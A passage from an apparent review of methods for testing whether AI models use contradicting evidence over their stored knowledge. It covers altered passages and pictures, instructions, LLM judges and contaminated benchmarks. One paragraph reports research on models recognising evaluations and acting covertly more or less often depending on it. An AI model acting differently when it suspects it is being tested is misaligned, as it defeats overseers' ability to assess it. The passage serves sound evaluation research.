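The false name was in the text both times, so a model could copy it once it had identified the picture. Having to identify the picture first made most of the models rely much more on stored knowledge. The effect depended on the fact, and there was almost no gap for celebrities' birth years. Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. When the prompt names the subject, attention to the passage suppresses the model's usual recall of the fact. A picture takes more layers to identify, and by then the recall has already happened.

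A high adoption rate on answers the model can copy is therefore weak evidence that it can use what it reads. Better test items require the model to infer the answer. A passage about the emblem could say that the star has one point at the top, one at the bottom and one on each side, without using the word "four". A question can also require the model to combine several linked facts. *CRiT-QA* (2026) keeps the original question and replaces the whole chain of facts behind it. For a question about where a film's director was born, for example, the tester would change both the director and the birthplace.

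The answer doesn't have to appear in the evidence. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and a model is asked which river flows through the tower's city, it should answer "the Tiber". It has to accept the false claim and then recall which river flows through Rome. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studies this combination, which is difficult for models.

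Multi-step questions are harder to build cleanly. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the answers in the passages for two-step questions and required a second model to reach the intended answer from each edited passage. The researchers warn that a translation or part of a name can still give away the original answer. A wrong answer may also come from a reasoning mistake, so the tester needs the same puzzle about an invented subject for comparison.

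### Instructions that choose the source

A test that includes the instruction "Answer only from the document" partly measures how well the model follows instructions, because the prompt specifies which source to use. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, this instruction affected the answers more than anything else.

Leaving out the instruction to use the evidence does not make a test neutral. A model given a document just before a question may reasonably infer that it should use the document, and "How many points does the star in this photograph have?" is itself a request to use the photograph.

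An instruction can also have almost no effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some had altered names or dates, and some described invented things. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative changed the average accuracy score by 0.012 on a scale from 1 to 5. The original prompt already told them to use only the listed facts, and most of the models made few mistakes.

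A good way to rule out a general weakness at following instructions is to compare agreeing and contradicting evidence under the same instruction. If a model follows the instruction with one passage and breaks it with the other, that weakness can't explain the gap. Sun, Bai and Dredze varied the strength of their instructions and found that overall scores changed, but the differences between kinds of passage stayed much the same.

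The tester can also give opposite instructions about the same item. A model that answers "four" when told to use the photograph and "three" when told to use its own knowledge must have access to both answers. If a model answers "three" both times, it either failed to perceive the fourth point or could not set its own knowledge aside.

### Evidence that looks like a mistake or a test

A model may reject altered evidence because the evidence is absurd. Jeripity Venkata looked at 60 false statements that Llama 4 Maverick had not accepted. Most concerned facts the model knew well, but one named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Another credited the television series *Breaking Bad* to a director who died in 1954. Any informed reader would doubt these two statements, so counting their rejection as a failure to use evidence would be misleading.

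A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research showing that larger models are better at this, and that recognising a test is a separate ability from acting on that recognition. An outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

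The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Much of this research is about safety-related behaviour, so it may not apply to tasks such as counting legs.

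In tests with pictures, warning models that some images were altered raised their accuracy by only about 4 points, so unspoken suspicion probably did not affect those results much. This is weaker evidence about newer models, which may react differently, and about documents, where suspicion could lead a model to reject the text.

The best remedy is to use evidence that could be real. Ma and colleagues collected rare but possible scenes, such as a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. Most of the models they tried gave 114 when asked what he had written. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer with the picture as without it on 26% of conflict items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 30%. Models therefore sometimes rely on stored knowledge even when the scene is possible. Mixing altered items with many ordinary ones also helps, because an unusual answer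 is no longer the safe guess.

### Facts the model already knows

A conflict item contradicts something the model already believes, so testers select facts that the model knows. But people often supply a document because they expect the model not to know its contents. Results from questions about the Mercedes-Benz emblem may therefore not apply to questions about a small company's price list.

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* recommends separate results for facts that a model can and cannot answer without context.

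Whether a model's earlier answer was right can greatly affect how often it follows a false statement. When Jeripity Venkata showed Llama 4 Maverick its earlier answer and then a false statement, the model followed the statement 83.0% of the time if the earlier answer was wrong and 56.6% if it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference, so one model's results with known facts do not reliably predict another's.

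Kochelka and colleagues chose facts that models were unlikely to know, from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages about local subjects. The best model could tell true, altered and invented lists apart 54% of the time, and the smallest models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Altered lists scored 0.049 points below true ones for accuracy, and invented lists 0.030 below. Clear conflicts still occurred with better-known events, as when a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620.

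The effect may have been so small because the facts were unfamiliar, but the task probably contributed. Turning a list into sentences is close to copying, and contradictions hardly affected copying in the study by Sun, Bai and Dredze. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask the same kind of question about famous, obscure and invented subjects. The results for obscure subjects would also show how readily a model accepts errors it cannot detect, which may be the greater risk in practice.

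### Judges with knowledge of their own

When answers are free text, researchers often have another model grade the answers against a reference answer. This reference is deliberately false, so it also conflicts with the grading model's own knowledge.

Sun, Bai and Dredze had people and GPT-4o grade the same 50 free-text answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home. The passage said that it can, and recommended honey with vinegar, sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated all this. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful, although it was supposed to compare the answer with the reference, which was "yes".

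Fifty examples are too few to measure the bias precisely. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 13 judges. They replaced each reference with a false one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed the reference it was given would accept the candidate that matched the replacement and reject the other.

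On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 77.1% with plausible replacements and 49.8% with unrelated ones. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and the judges' most serious problem was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. When the false reference matched the judge's own belief, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that stored knowledge caused the errors.

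GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although Sun, Bai and Dredze suggest that the problem might get worse in stronger models. A Qwen model trained to reason also lost far less than a similar one without that training. Changing the prompt helped less reliably. With unrelated replacements on the science questions, a firmer instruction cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2.

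A judge's bias can be mistaken for a property of the tested models. Kochelka and colleagues had two judges grade the same sentences. Kimi K3 scored altered facts 0.049 points below true ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.177 points below. DeepSeek's agreement with people fell from 0.555 on the examples used to develop its prompt to 0.350 on new ones, while Kimi's stayed at about 0.71. But even Kimi favored true facts over altered ones by 0.19 points relative to human graders, which is large enough to account for the whole 0.049-point difference.

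Judges do better on ordinary questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the model used its own knowledge instead of the reference. But a judge that does well on ordinary items may still do badly on conflict items. Testers should compare a judge's verdicts with people's on fresh examples, separately for true and altered evidence. Sun, Bai and Dredze avoided the problem in their main experiments by using multiple-choice questions.

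### Unreported doubts and traces of editing

Multiple choice leaves a model no room to add that the evidence looks wrong. Two models might both choose "lower" for a trial in which a toaster reduced blood pressure, even if only one of them noticed that the result was absurd. A model can add a warning in free text, but it may not. For example, the Qwen models that repeated a faulty calculator's output had often written the correct number in their reasoning.

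Mo and colleagues scored each model's reasoning separately from its answers, sorting it by whether it openly recognised an implausible treatment, explained it away or gave no sign of detecting it. One response cast doubt on an entire article because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. A tester can also ask in a new conversation whether anything in the document conflicts with established facts. This shows whether the model can detect the conflict, but not whether it noticed it when it first answered.

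A correct answer can be misleading too. An image editor may leave smeared fur around an added leg, and a model could avoid the usual number because of the smear. Editors also make changes that nobody requested. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by outlining the object that should change, such as seagulls that the editor turns into pigeons. It then requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it.

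That check can't rule out traces inside the outline. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adds a *no-op* control, in which the picture passes through the editor with no change requested. If a model's answer differs between the original and this copy, the editing process itself has an effect. Another control is to start with a real photograph of a three-legged dog and add the missing leg. The right answer is now "four", so a model that treats signs of editing as a cue for an unusual number will get it wrong.

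The image editor may also share the prior being tested. Wang and colleagues had to reject many generated pictures, and they suggest that image generators favour familiar arrangements, although some pictures were rejected only because they were unclear or of poor quality. If a picture meant to show five legs actually shows four, a model that answers "four" is right.

### Published items in training data

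Once a benchmark is public, its pictures and answers can enter the training data of later models. Developers may also deliberately train on similar material. A higher score could then reflect practice with one kind of puzzle.

Training can raise a model's score on one kind of picture more than on others. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on VLMBias. Before training, both had scored 0% on the benchmark's altered animals. Afterward, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 23.1% or 34.6%, depending on the training method, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 22% with either method. Gains on logos, flags and game boards were smaller and inconsistent. The training used none of the benchmark's pictures, so removing exact copies from the training data would not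 prevent this kind of gain.

Training can also change the prior. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of making an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rely less on its expectations. With one existing method, "Post-hoc", the model answered 385 items correctly without the picture, up from 147, because it now expected more of the unusual answers. Without a closed-book check, this change would have looked like better use of the pictures. Their own method trained the model only on sentences about rare scenes, with no pictures, and raised its accuracy from 51.3% to 59.0%.

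*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) argues that a model's earlier exposure to test items distorts its absolute accuracy more than the measured shift between having an input and lacking it. This is convincing for removal tests, where familiarity with the item affects both conditions. It is less convincing for conflict items, because a model that has memorised "five" as the answer for an edited picture will appear to respond to the edit.

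Fresh test items are a better remedy, and they are now cheap to make. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used an image model to edit 4,396 pictures in about 17 hours for roughly 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan each. Those pictures were for training, so the low price also makes it easier for developers to teach models this kind of task. New pictures are also not enough if they are of a familiar kind. Sun and colleagues use both web photographs and generated images, and don't assume that models have never seen such material.

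A tester can also change old test items in ways that keep the right answer. When Alam flipped VLMBias pictures vertically and told models to report the parts as "items", the average accuracy of 14 models rose from 11.6% to 20.7%. A model that had memorised the published answers would probably do worse on the changed versions. The rise suggests that familiar scenes and words hurt these models more than memorised answers helped them.

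### A combined protocol

No single remedy covers all eight limits, but a tester can combine them in one study:

1. Choose famous, obscure and invented subjects. Record each model's closed-book answer and its confidence, and report known and unknown facts separately.
2. Make changes that could occur in reality. For each item, prepare ordinary evidence, altered evidence, a copy that went through the editor unchanged, and a version that hides the decisive detail.
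3. In some items, make the model work the answer out. Pair each of these with the same puzzle about an invented subject.
4. Have people answer every item without knowing the intended answer, and check for changes outside the edited area.
5. Mix altered items with ordinary ones. Run each item with no instruction about sources, with an instruction to use only the evidence, and with an instruction to use only stored knowledge.
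6. Report evidence-consistent, prior-consistent and other answers, along with shifts in probability where the model provides them.
7. Use fixed answer options for the main score. Collect free-text answers on a sample, and check any automated judge against people, separately for ordinary and altered evidence.
8. In separate conversations, ask what the evidence shows and whether it conflicts with established facts.
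9. Keep part of the test private. For each new model, repeat the closed-book check and add new items with kinds of object and change that earlier versions did not use.
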